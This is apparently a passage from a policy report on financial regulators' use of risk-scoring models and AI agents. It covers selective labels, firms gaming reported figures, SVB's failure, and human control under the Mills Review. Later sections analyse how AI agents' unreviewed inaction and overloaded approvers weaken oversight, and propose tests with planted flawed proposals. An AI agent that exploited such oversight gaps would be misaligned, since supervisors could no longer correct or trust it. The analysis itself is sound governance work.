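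Random selection matters as much as the record. If examiners had picked the 50 brokers because of tips, a 10% hit rate could be far above the rate among other brokers. An analyst who didn't know how the examiners chose could say only that between 5 and 955 of the 1,000 brokers were offenders. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the general problem, in which decision-makers see information that the algorithm lacks and the data may give only a range. A single estimate requires assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and that every type of case has some chance of selection. A lottery that includes every type of firm satisfies both assumptions.

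Authorities with few random visits can use differences between supervisors to estimate how common offenders are among firms that only some supervisors would examine, an approach developed in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). Suppose an authority randomly assigns 100 similar lenders to each of two supervisors. One examines 30 and finds 9 offenders, while the other examines 10 and finds 5. If the stricter supervisor would have examined every lender the other did, her 20 extra visits found 4 offenders, a rate of 20%. But neither supervisor's records provide any evidence about offending among the 70 lenders in each hundred that neither would have examined.

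De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when labels are selectively missing, even if the data include everything the experts saw. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing labels. This could help a supervisor with little data, but it would also build any mistake the experts share into the model.

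Selective labels distort tests as well as training. In the earlier 10,000-firm example, the model flagged 70 harmful firms and missed 30. If examiners visited every flagged firm and only 50 of the others, they would probably find no harmful firms among those 50, and the model's recall would appear to be 100% instead of 70%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart diagnosis, cites earlier work in which tests limited to patients with known outcomes gave substantially inaccurate estimates of a model's performance on everyone else.

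A warning sign is a group of firms that examiners rarely visit and that has a low recorded risk, but where they find problems at an ordinary rate when they do visit. Wiles's summary of an FCA literature review, *FCA conducts literature review on bias in supervised machine learning*, identifies data affected by past decisions, exclusion and sampling as the main potential source of bias. Technical fixes can help, but may reduce accuracy or create bias against other groups.

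### When firms respond to the model

Goodhart's law applies to risk scores because firms can change the figures a model relies on. High arrears may predict failure well as long as lenders don't care how the regulator uses the figure. But once high arrears lead to examinations, lenders have a reason to lower them.

A lender could lower its risk score by checking more carefully whether borrowers can repay, which is what the regulator wants. It could also reschedule overdue loans so that they no longer count as overdue, or sell a few bad loans before each quarter ends to keep reported arrears just below a known threshold. Unlike more careful lending, these methods lower the score without making borrowers safer.

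Manipulation can be hard to see in the model's results. Suppose the model flags lenders that report high arrears. Of 100 lenders it flags, 15 fail, and of 400 it doesn't flag, 8 fail. Then 20 of the flagged lenders reschedule their loans and report low arrears, and 3 of those 20 still fail. Of the 80 lenders still flagged, 12 fail. That is 15%, as before, so the flags look just as accurate. The model now misses 11 failures instead of 8, but the failure rate among unflagged lenders has risen only from 2% to 2.6%.

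Analysts have a better chance of spotting manipulation in the returns themselves. They can look for a cluster of firms just below a threshold, or for arrears that fall while complaints rise and cash runs down. They should also check whether a firm changed a definition or assumption shortly before a figure improved.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) did this at least twice in the year before it failed, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. (SVBFG was the bank's parent company.) The bank's estimate of how much economic value it would lose if interest rates rose was over the bank's own limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. In April 2022 managers assumed that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which made its long-term bonds look less risky even though the bonds and deposits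 hadn't changed. Reviewers found the new assumption poorly supported, since the bank had little history with its many new deposits and rates were rising fast.

In October 2022 SVB also changed the assumptions in its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank has enough ready money to survive heavy withdrawals. At the end of August the test had shown a 30-day shortfall of about $18 billion. The new assumptions cut the amount the bank needed by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew of the change and planned to assess it in 2023. The reviewers could not establish what managers intended, but they considered changing assumptions an inappropriate way to get back within a limit.

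Reported figures can also be too optimistic even when no bank is trying to deceive anyone. *Supervising Failing banks* describes book equity as partly a product of supervision, because supervisors make troubled American banks recognise losses. Banks in Brazil likewise reported more problem loans after a supervisor contacted them. A model that relies on such figures may underestimate the risk at a bank that no supervisor has challenged recently.

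These examples support keeping at least part of a model secret. Firms can't aim just below a threshold they don't know, or choose which figures to improve if they don't know the inputs. But secrecy also keeps honest firms from pointing out errors or learning which risks to reduce, and it keeps outside researchers from finding faults. Large firms may work out the rules anyway by sharing information with each other.

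American stress tests show that secrecy can be hard to sustain. The Federal Reserve (Fed) uses models to estimate large banks' losses in a severe downturn, and the results affect how much capital the banks must hold. Business groups sued over the models' opacity, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, and the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 in October 2025 to propose making them more transparent. Under the proposal, the Fed would publish the models and scenarios every year and invite comments on important changes before using them (Federal Reserve staff memo, 2025). EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that the Fed completed its changes on 30 September 2026.

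That case doesn't settle what a supervisor should publish about risk scores, because a stress test helps set a capital requirement, so a bank needs to understand it, whereas a risk score may lead only to a phone call. For such a score, a reasonable compromise would be to publish the outcome, the types of input and the error rates, but keep the exact weights and threshold confidential as far as disclosure duties allow. Random visits would also help, because a firm can't avoid them by adjusting its return.

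Analysts can also choose inputs that are harder to fake. If a lender can quickly cut its reported arrears by rescheduling loans, the model should include the cash it received from borrowers, which the supervisor can check against bank statements. If improving a figure honestly is easier than faking it, publishing the input may encourage firms to make real improvements.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the rise in interest rates

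A model can also become less accurate because the economy changes, which statisticians call drift. In a recession, more firms may fail at every level of risk. The problem is harder when the meaning of an input changes. A large holding of government bonds looks safe while interest rates are steady, but when rates rise, the bonds' market value falls. Training data mainly from years of low rates would include few banks with heavy bond losses, so a model trained on it could not have learned how dangerous those losses were.

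SVB grew from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Its customers were mostly technology companies backed by venture capital, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds. American accounting rules let a bank value bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so when the bonds lost value, much of the loss did not reduce SVB's reported capital.

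On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The Fed's screens did detect some of the danger. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another part of the review, reports that SVB failed the San Francisco Reserve Bank's earnings screens from the first quarter of 2022 and its liquidity screen from the fourth. A special report in June 2022 listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their best-quality capital. SVB was on the list, and every bank ranked above it was smaller.

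| Date | Warning | Supervisors' response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | An examination finds basic weaknesses in how SVB manages liquidity | Six formal findings |
| July 2022 | SVB plans how to fix shortfalls in its own liquidity stress test | An August letter still calls its liquidity buffer sufficient |
| November 2022 | SVB's model predicts rising interest income while actual income falls | One formal finding; a planned downgrade that comes too late |
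| February 2023 | Staff tell the Fed's board about SVB's bond losses | Plans for staff training and industry outreach |

The screens did not capture how fast depositors might leave. The Fed's surveillance reports did not account for an extreme outflow, and the simple liquidity measures drawn from regulatory returns were unsuited to SVB's customers. By those measures the bank looked strong, with growing deposits and many bonds with little default risk.

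*The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting* (2024) uses a model that includes both weaknesses. If withdrawals force a bank to sell some of the bonds it carries at cost, it has to revalue all of them, and the sudden loss of capital may frighten more depositors. Applied to SVB's past accounts, the model showed that the bank was at first solvent but arguably already short of liquidity. In later quarters it was arguably insolvent as well, if forced sales pushed prices down far enough. But the researchers built the model after SVB failed, when they knew which weaknesses to include.

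SVB's good ratings also made its problems harder to find. Supervisors had given its liquidity the top rating, so under their guidelines for smaller banks they reviewed it lightly. One examiner might cover interest rates, investments and liquidity in two or three weeks. A larger, more specialised team began an examination in August 2021 and produced the six findings. Supervisors had also rated its interest-rate risk satisfactory, and they postponed a full examination of it until the third quarter of 2023, but the bank failed before then. This is the selective-labels problem within a single bank, because a good rating made supervisors less likely to find evidence that the rating was wrong.

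According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, supervisors underestimated SVB's weaknesses as it grew and, once they had identified them, did not make the bank fix them fast enough. They kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. The new supervisory team inherited a favourable rating and hesitated to lower it within seven months without more examination work. The Fed's inspector general reached a similar view in a separate review, noting that supervisors identified various problems but did not downgrade the bank until August 2022 (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

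Fed staff who had not supervised SVB wrote the internal review in about six weeks, and in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) they acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later commissioned another review from the consultancy Starling. According to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, that review found that staff knew or should have known about the vulnerabilities by March 2022. It also found that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. A second interim report found that staff did take substantial action but did not resolve the problems, and blamed divided authority between the Fed's board and its regional banks.

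The 2023 review concluded that the looser approach the Fed adopted after a 2018 law had made supervisors less assertive, but Starling found that the law's requirements did not cause the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren called Starling's report an attempt to rewrite history. The Fed did not release the full text with the September findings. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) notes that Starling's first findings assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, so the new review is not entirely new evidence.

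Still, slow action looks like the larger failure. The findings on liquidity came out sixteen months before the run, and the list of unrealised losses nine months before. A better model might have shown how the bond losses and uninsured deposits made each other worse, but its warnings would have gone to the same supervisors, and the internal reviewers could not tell how the warnings those supervisors already had influenced their work. The Fed now requires examination teams to send its supervision leaders a monthly report of any matter on which the teams were unsure whether to act.

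### A monitoring routine

An authority can check a model's inputs every quarter, long before it learns which firms failed. Analysts should compare each firm with those in the training data. If hardly any training firms had 94% of their deposits uninsured or tripled in size in two years, a person should assess any firm that did, whatever its score. Analysts should also look for late regulatory returns, items whose definitions have changed and reported values that suddenly cluster below a threshold.

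Once a year, supervisors should check the model's calibration by comparing the number of failures it predicted with the number that occurred, separately for each type of firm. Suppose the model gives 400 car lenders and 800 brokers an average failure risk of 5% in each group, so it predicts 20 failures among lenders and 40 among brokers. If 31 lenders and 29 brokers fail, the total of 60 matches the prediction, but the model has underestimated the risk at lenders and overestimated it at brokers.

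A rough test shows whether such a gap could be luck. With *O* observed failures, *E* predicted ones and *p*ᵢ the score of firm *i*:

*z* = (*O* − *E*) / √Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

If every firm scores 5%, *z* is 2.5 for the lenders and −1.8 for the brokers. Values above 2 or below −2 deserve investigation, although one in twenty groups would show such a value by chance. Failures also tend to cluster in bad years, which makes large values more common than the formula implies. The fairest comparison for failures uses firms randomly selected to go unvisited, but analysts need random visits to obtain misconduct outcomes at all.

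Whenever a firm that the model did not flag fails or seriously harms its customers, someone should work out why. The same person should review flagged firms that failed because nobody acted in time, so that the authority doesn't rebuild the model to fix a problem with its staff.

| What the review finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| The return lacked an important fact | Ask for it on the form, or get it elsewhere |
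| The firm reported false or flattering figures | Add cross-checks and random visits |
| The training data contained no similar case | Send similar firms to a specialist until there is enough data |
| The model flagged the firm but supervisors acted late | Name the person who must respond, and set a deadline |

To tell these cases apart, the authority needs the dates on which the data arrived, the model raised the flag, a supervisor read it and the firm had to respond. SVB belongs partly in the third row and mostly in the fourth.

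If the model still ranks firms well but predicts too few failures overall, analysts can correct the probabilities without retraining it. When the base rate changes from *b* to *b*′ and nothing else changes,

new odds = old odds × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

Adjusting for a rise in the base rate from 2% to 4% changes a score of 5% to about 10%. The adjustment keeps firms in the same order, so it can't correct the ranking when an input's relationship to risk has changed, as it did for bonds in 2022. Analysts then need to retrain the model or add inputs.

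A sensible rule would be to retrain the model once a year, or sooner if its ranking gets clearly worse or a regulatory return changes. Analysts should hold out the most recent year for testing and adopt the new version only if it beats both the old one and a simple rule such as ranking lenders by arrears. Retraining during a crisis is risky because the newest data may contain only a handful of failures, so it may be safer to lower the threshold temporarily and visit more firms. Each retraining also has to keep the weights for unvisited firms, or the 4:1 split between lenders and brokers will gradually come back.

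Before anyone depends on the model, the authority should set the conditions for withdrawing it. It could withdraw the model if the forecasts fail to beat the simple rule two years running, if an essential return ends, or if examiners find that many firms have manipulated an important input. Someone other than the model's developers should decide whether to withdraw it. Supervisors could then rank firms by the simple rule while analysts look for the fault, provided the authority has kept the rule up to date and staff still know how to use it.

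## How forecasts move decisions to other people and systems

The team that supervises Marlow Street Finance is responsible for 2,000 car lenders. In April the model flags 60 of them, and the supervisor dismisses 15 flags and orders 45 examinations. If an analyst had raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 in March, the model would have flagged only 35 lenders, and Marlow Street, which scored 0.31, would not have been one of them. The supervisor would still have had the power to examine it, but he would have had little reason to consider doing so.

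The supervisor dismissed 15 lenders after reading their files, and each dismissal is recorded with his name and reasons. The analyst's edit would have excluded more lenders, but the only record of it might be a line in a settings file with a note about workload.

### Choices that settle many cases at once

The choice of label can affect even more lenders than the choice of threshold. If managers decide that the model should predict mistreatment of borrowers instead of failure, the rank of all 2,000 lenders may change. The order of the flags on the screen also affects which files the supervisor reads. If he has time for only 40 of the 60 files and the screen sorts them by score, he will probably never open the last 20. Sorting by number of customers would leave out a different 20. The screen's designer therefore helps decide which files are read, perhaps without realizing it.

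Before the authority had a model, nobody read all 2,000 files either. Supervisors picked out a few lenders because of a complaint, a tip or something they remembered, and nobody decided to leave the rest unexamined. The model therefore did not take 1,940 decisions away from people who used to make them. The forecast changes who chooses the 60 and makes that choice much more systematic.

Forecasts do not always shift authority. The restaurant inspectors in Boston, for example, mostly kept to their own choices. Under FINRA's Rule 4111, the transfer is formal. The rule states the thresholds that bring a brokerage under review, and the SEC approved them after public comment, so a broker who objects to a threshold knows where it came from. The transfer is harder to notice when supervisors keep their formal powers but use them only on firms that a system selects.

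### From judging cases to designing systems

The public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this kind of change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. At first, officials assessed each file with considerable freedom. Bovens and Zouridis call this a street-level bureaucracy, borrowing a term for public servants who deal with people directly. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a computer prompts them and limits their options. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles ordinary cases from start to finish. For example, a camera photographs a speeding car, software finds the owner's address, and a fine arrives in the post.

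Discretion remains at the last stage, because somebody still has to turn the law into instructions for a computer. If students who live with their parents get a smaller grant, for example, whoever decides how the software should treat a student who goes home every weekend decides it for every such student in the country. Bovens and Zouridis therefore saw system analysts and software designers as the key officials in such agencies. They thought the new systems applied the law very accurately, but asked who would control the designers' discretion and how people with unusual circumstances would get a fair decision.

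Their account fits some parts of supervision better than others. Deciding whether a car was speeding takes one measurement, but deciding whether a lender treats its borrowers fairly may take sixty loan files and a conversation with the sales manager, so a system-level examination is hard to imagine. Choosing which lenders to examine, however, needs only a score and a threshold, and software can do it for every firm each quarter. An authority can therefore be at all three stages at once, with examiners at street level, staff who triage complaints at screen level, and a system that selects the firms. If an outsider asked the examiners whether people still make the decisions, they would truthfully say yes, even though a system selected the firms they examine.

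The analogy also fails because a motorist who gets a wrong fine knows about it and can object, whereas the customers of a lender that the model didn't select don't know that anyone made a choice. The designers of a selection system therefore get much less correction from the public than the designers of a fines system.

### Five roles for the human

The Mills Review has proposed giving software a larger part in the steps between selection and decision. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, uses a five-level scale of autonomy adapted from Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). An AI agent here is a system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using other software. The levels take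 their names from what is left for the human:

- As an operator, the person does the task and uses AI as a tool.
- As a collaborator, the person plans and acts together with the AI.
- As a consultant, the person gives guidance while the AI does more of the work.
- As an approver, the person authorises key steps that the AI has prepared or started.
- As an observer, the person monitors results while the AI acts continuously within limits set beforehand.

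The review defines the consultant level less clearly than the others. Its executive summary describes an AI that compares options and recommends one, "while the human decides". A diagram describes an AI that leads while the human gives guidance, and another passage describes one that carries out tasks and asks for guidance when necessary. For Marlow Street, under the first version, the supervisor reads a recommendation and then decides whether to examine the lender. Under the other two, the agent could make that decision after asking him what he knows about the loans the lender bought in February. An authority that adopted this level would have to specify which version it meant.

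Mills expects the risks to change along the scale. With an operator, the main risk is that the AI's output is inaccurate. Collaborators and consultants may rely on the output too much or challenge it too little. With an approver, more depends on the permissions and safeguards that someone set in advance. With an observer, it becomes harder to establish who is accountable and how to correct mistakes. This is close to Bovens and Zouridis's argument, since at each step the outcome depends more on choices that people made before the case arose.

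The scale was made for AI agents in general, and most of the review is about firms and consumers. The FCA's web page *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists the review's evidence: responses from firms and other bodies, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups and a comparison of international approaches. The list includes no trial of agents doing supervisory work, so the proposals for the FCA's own use of them rest mostly on argument.

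### What recommendation 6 would give to agents

The sixth of the review's seven priority recommendations is that the FCA consider building an "agentic supervisory model". Mills says agents would make the supervision of individual firms more efficient, leaving people to concentrate on work that needs judgement, and would also look for risks that no single firm can see. For example, if a software company updates a model that fifty lenders use, each lender might notice a few odd decisions and dismiss them, but a regulator with data from all fifty could spot the pattern.

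The recommendation has five parts. First, the FCA would build AI tools for authorisation, supervision, enforcement and administration, and automate routine, lower-risk processes. Second, it would prepare for AI agents to handle more of the supervisory process, including sorting firms' submissions, testing evidence against the FCA's expectations, writing information requests and keeping logs of open issues. Third, it would build tools to monitor complaints, prices and trading across many firms in nearly real time. Fourth, it would bring supervision, policy, intelligence and enforcement closer together so that staff act on findings faster, and replace some periodic reporting with data sent when an event occurs. Fifth, it would train its staff and update its rules on who is accountable.

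Mills says the FCA's own AI should reach the "Consultant and Approver levels, not Observer", with human supervisors still responsible for key decisions. The examples in the table come from the review, except for the last column, which gives a choice that people could miss at each level.

| Human role | What agents would do for supervisors | What may go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and collaborator | Search, summarise, draft and check information | Whether a summary left out the important page |
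| Consultant | Monitor risk indicators, link evidence across firms, propose enquiries, consult supervisors at points of judgement | Which points count as points of judgement |
| Approver | Prepare actions, information requests and findings for approval; keep monitoring and pass on exceptions | Firms that the agent did not pass on |
| Observer | Nothing proposed for the FCA | Individual decisions |

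The limit is sensible, but it covers an agent's actions much better than its inaction. At the approver level, an agent needs a supervisor's approval to send Marlow Street an information request, but not to conclude that the firm's return shows nothing exceptional. If the agent monitors 2,000 lenders and refers 60, the supervisor approves or refuses 60 proposals and is at best an observer for the other 1,940. The limit would do nothing about harmful firms among those 1,940 unless someone also checked a sample of them.

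The recommendation to automate routine processes raises a similar question. When software closes a simple case in six minutes, either a person approves each closure or the software is working at something like the observer level. Mills doesn't say which the FCA should choose. Requiring approval for every trivial closure would waste much of the time saved, so the FCA should probably allow observer-level automation where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and say openly that it does so.

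Mills would keep people responsible for engaging with firms, except in "agent-to-agent communication", where the FCA's agent would exchange information with the firm's agent. In Brazil, private contact from supervisors seems to have changed what banks reported and whom they lent to. If a query alone can have such effects, the decision to send one is a supervisory act, even when machines send and answer it. A firm might react less to an automated query than to a call from its supervisor, but nobody knows yet.

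On thresholds, Mills asks the FCA to consider how it sets its tolerances and risk appetite, so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage innovation or reasonable risk-taking. The warning is useful because a regulator that sees more small problems may feel obliged to act on them. The recommendation doesn't cover who should set the thresholds or be able to change them. Under an agentic model, whoever controls them would have more influence than almost any supervisor over which firms hear from the FCA.

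Mills is fairly cautious about the pace. He recommends phasing in the model and focusing on the biggest risks, with longer transitions or simpler arrangements for small firms. He leaves open whether the FCA's and firms' agents should communicate widely or only case by case. The trade publication A-Team Insight points out that near-continuous supervision would also need rules about what an FCA agent may request or infer, and that it could generate a lot of noise. That is likely because misconduct is rare, and checking firms every day instead of every quarter gives a model about ninety times as many chances to raise a false alarm.

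### What the FCA has said since

The FCA's board hasn't publicly adopted these recommendations. At its meeting on 25 June 2026, members noted the draft review, acknowledged its value and wanted to reflect further (FCA, 2026). The executive was to study the recommendations over the summer and return to the board to agree what to do with them. When the review came out on 6 July, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said its recommendations built on work the FCA was already doing, including its own use of AI, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*. By early December, the FCA did not appear to have decided on recommendation 6.

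Meanwhile, the FCA has continued to develop agents. The day before the board meeting, Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, told a technology conference that the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where professional investors and institutions trade. The FCA would use it alongside supervisors' judgement to tackle market abuse faster, drawing on data that grow by a billion rows a day.

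In October, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer gave more detail in a speech at a Bloomberg event (Rusu, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, 2026). She described agentic tools and automation for supervising the transaction reports of about 9,000 smaller wholesale firms, including a "market first responder agent" (EconoTimes, *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows*, 2026). She said automation should give supervisors more time for complex work. The same day, the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" (quoted in Law360).

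Three days later, Rathi's draft speech for the City of London's annual City Dinner described agents as assistants that could bring together a firm's returns and intelligence and flag concerning details for staff. The draft gave no timetable. It left human specialists to judge AI-driven market manipulation and risks to the wider financial system, EconoTimes reported.

The assistant in Rathi's speech would be at the lower levels of Mills's scale. The first responder is harder to place. It looks for signs of abuse in past trades rather than forecasting firm risk, but it could shift authority in much the same way, depending on what it is allowed to do with an alert. A-Team Insight notes that an agent that can close alerts has more authority than one that only summarises them, even if both use the same model. When a human first responder finds nothing wrong, the case usually ends there. If the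 FCA's agent can also close cases, it will decide most of them, but it isn't yet clear from the FCA's public statements whether it can.

The FCA has also been recruiting for what Bovens and Zouridis would call system-level posts. Hundreds applied for two senior AI jobs, one of them Head of Agentic AI and Data Science Research, which covers research strategy and the governance of models. Whoever gets that job could influence how the FCA treats thousands of firms without ever deciding an individual case. This counts in the FCA's favour, because it is better for a named senior official to make such choices than whoever maintains the software.

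### What a real refusal takes

In November, the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). Mills wants the FCA's own AI to meet the standards it expects of firms. But a rule about who answers for a bad decision doesn't give the person who signs it any ability to prevent it.

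This gap matters most at the approver level. Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms, says the review found that the existing rules for firms work well while people are operators, collaborators or consultants, but are strained at the approver and observer stages, where meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate. If so, the highest level that Mills recommends for the FCA is one where firms would struggle to show that a person was in control.

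Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose agents prepare 40 information requests a day for one supervisor, who has two hours to review them. That is three minutes each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check 6 and has to sign the other 34 more or less on trust. With *n* proposals, *t* minutes per proper check, *T* minutes available and a chance *d* that a proper check reveals a mistake,

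share of mistakes caught = *d* × *T* / (*nt*)

as long as *T* is no more than *nt*. If a proper check finds 80% of mistakes, she catches 0.8 × 120/800, or 12% of them. If 4 of the 40 requests are mistaken, she stops about one every two days and sends out the rest. Picking the most doubtful 6 would improve on this, although she would first have to know which were doubtful. To check everything she would need more than thirteen hours a day.

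Agents that can do longer tasks make the problem worse. Mills cites research in which leading models could complete software tasks of around 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, with a success rate of about 50%. Those lengths are how long the tasks take a person, and supervisory work may differ from programming. But if an agent does a day and a half's worth of casework on a lender before proposing a restriction, twenty minutes may no longer be enough to check that work properly.

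The supervisor also needs information that the agent did not choose for her. An agent's proposal to send Marlow Street a request might include the arrears and complaints but leave out the loans bought in February, because the agent gave them little weight. She can refuse sensibly only if she can open the original return, see the evidence against the proposal and compare the lender with some that the agent considered and dropped. A second agent assigned to argue against the first might help, and A-Team Insight describes such a workflow for market surveillance. The second agent would help less if both used the same model and missed the same things.

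Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI* reports that FINRA warned brokerage firms that agents may act without meaningful human validation when limits and approval steps are unclear, and that their chains of reasoning can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. A public authority's own agents could have the same problems.

Finally, she needs the authority to refuse a proposal without being penalized for it. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a written explanation and a meeting with a manager, most busy people will approve. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners reportedly thought it safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake. Once an agent proposes an action and the system stores the proposal, doing nothing may become the riskier choice. If she refuses and the lender collapses, there is a record of her overruling a correct proposal, but if she approves an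 unnecessary request, the lender wastes a few days and hardly anyone notices. She may then approve proposals that she privately thinks are weak. Managers could reduce this pressure by reviewing a sample of approvals as strictly as refusals.

Mills recognises much of this when discussing firms. He writes that oversight is "not a simple safeguard", because it weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. He tells firms to decide what reviewers should see and how to record their challenges to the output, with stronger controls for actions that are hard to reverse. Recommendation 6 doesn't set numerical limits for the FCA, such as a maximum number of proposals per supervisor or a minimum time for reviewing a restriction on a firm's business. Without such limits, a promise that people will stay in charge is hard to test.

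One direct way to test whether human approval catches errors is to plant some. Airports do this with baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons into ordinary scans. A regulator could add 20 deliberately flawed proposals to a month's queue, such as ones with another firm's figures in the file, and stop any that supervisors approved from reaching a firm. If supervisors refused only 5 of the 20, the refusal rate would be 25%, with a margin of error from about 9% to 49%. That range is wide, but all of it is below 50%, so the result would be enough to show that human approval wasn't catching most errors of that sort.

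### When central decisions are better

Moving decisions away from supervisors can have benefits. A single model with a single threshold avoids the inconsistency found between American bank examiners, so a lender's chance of an examination doesn't depend on which supervisor covers it. Outsiders can also inspect a written rule, at least in principle, unlike the habits of fifty supervisors. If the rule proves wrong, the regulator can correct it everywhere with one change.

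In Boston, algorithms picked out dirtier restaurants than inspectors did, which is some evidence for choosing centrally which restaurants to inspect. No comparable study in financial supervision seems to have measured whether central rules made the treatment of firms more consistent, or whether consistency led to better results.

The argument is strongest for fixed scoring models. Mills warns that the general-purpose models behind many agents may answer similar questions differently depending on wording, context or settings, which is hard to justify where firms need consistent treatment. An authority that replaced many supervisors with one such agent could still treat similar firms inconsistently. It would be safer to rank firms with a fixed model and use agents to collect and summarise the evidence.

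Rusu also argues that automation gives supervisors more time for complex work, but that depends on how the time is used. If the expected 60,000 extra businesses arrive and the FCA's headcount stays the same, the number of firms per employee will rise from about 6 to 17. The FCA will supervise the new businesses only for money laundering, so many will need little attention. Still, PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* concludes that staff alone can't cover the increase and that the FCA will need software to rank risks and direct investigators. Some of the time automation saves may therefore go to supervising more firms instead of working on harder cases. That could be a good use of the time, but each supervisor would have more proposals to approve and no more time for each.

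A reasonable compromise is to select most firms centrally and let supervisors choose the rest. A regulator with 200 visits a year might fill 150 places from the ranking, give 20 to firms drawn at random and leave 30 to supervisors, who would record why they chose each firm. If supervisors' choices revealed more harm than the firms at the bottom of the ranked 150, managers could give supervisors more places the next year, and fewer if they revealed less. Supervisors would stay in practice at finding trouble, and the regulator would learn how useful their judgement is.

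### Signs that authority has moved

Nobody announces a gradual shift in who or what makes decisions, so an authority has to look for it in records it would otherwise have little reason to keep. No single figure is enough to show the shift, because most figures can change for harmless reasons.

| Sign | What would suggest a shift | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Supervisors reject fewer proposals, although the proposals are no more accurate | The authority has added the facts that used to justify overrides |
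| Review time per case | People approve files faster than anyone could read them | The remaining cases are simpler or better presented |
| Share of examinations begun by staff | It falls towards zero | The model now finds the same firms earlier |
| Examining skill | Staff judge old cases less well without the score | The authority has hired many new people |
| Control of thresholds | Analysts or suppliers can change them without a manager's approval | None, because this is a fact about permissions |

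A falling override rate doesn't by itself show that supervisors trust the model too much. Suppose they dismissed 30% of flags last year and 5% this year. If precision rose from 12% to 60%, they were right to trust the flags more. If it stayed at 12%, most flags are still false alarms, and supervisors have probably stopped looking for reasons to reject them. Analysts should also count partial overrides. If a supervisor approves every visit but reduces half of them to a phone call, the record shows perfect agreement even though the supervisor changed half of the visits.

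The median review time is more informative than the average, because one file left open over lunch can raise the average enough to hide dozens of ten-second approvals. Managers could time a few careful reviews and count how many ordinary reviews take less than half as long. Supervisors who know about the measure may leave files open on purpose, so review time works better as an occasional check than as a target.

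The share of examinations that staff initiate affects the model's forecasts as well as the staff. Supervisors who pursue their own suspicions sometimes find kinds of misconduct that the model misses. If every examination starts from the model's list, the training data will rarely include these cases.

Loss of skill is the slowest change and the hardest to reverse. The FCA argues in *Composing the future*, a speech about financial markets, that technology makes skilled analysts more valuable and that AI cannot replace judgement. But analysts usually acquire judgement by working through simple cases, which authorities automate first. An authority could check for loss of skill by giving supervisors ten closed cases a year, without scores or summaries, and comparing their conclusions with what later happened. New recruits would also need some real routine cases, even if software could close them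 faster.

Control of thresholds is the easiest sign to check, and arguably the first to check. The authority needs a log of every change to a label, threshold or default ranking, with the name of the person who approved it, the reason and the number of firms it added or removed. The log should include changes made by an outside supplier's updates. In the opening example, the entry would have read "25 lenders no longer flagged". A manager who saw that might still have approved the change, but would have known it was a decision about 25 lenders.

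Hardly any of this is public. FINRA publishes its thresholds in Rule 4111 and must go back to the SEC to change them. US law and regulations also state the capital ratios that trigger prompt corrective action. Both are simple rules that don't involve a machine-learning score. No financial authority appears to publish override rates for its risk forecasts, review times for proposals, or tests of its staff's unaided judgement.

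The FCA comes closest to reporting the share of examinations begun by staff, because it publishes the share of its supervisory cases that it identifies itself, which is rising. But that figure combines cases found by supervisors with cases flagged by software, so it could keep rising even if supervisors started fewer cases of their own. Reporting the two separately would show whether that was happening. The FCA already reports on 50 service standards every year, so it could add review times and override rates to the same publication with little extra work.

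## Holding the regulator to account for forecast-led decisions

Published override rates and review times would show how a regulator usually treats its forecasts, but not why it stopped one lender from trading and left another alone. A lender that lost four months of business will ask what evidence the regulator had against it, and investors who lost their savings in a collapsed firm will ask why the regulator did nothing. Both would want to see the stored risk score. If it was 0.31, the lender would argue that the regulator had acted on a guess, while the investors would argue that the regulator had been warned.

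In the UK, several groups can ask for an answer, with very different powers to get one.

| Who asks | What they can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The supervised firm | Written reasons for an imposed requirement, then a tribunal | Few firms use these rights |
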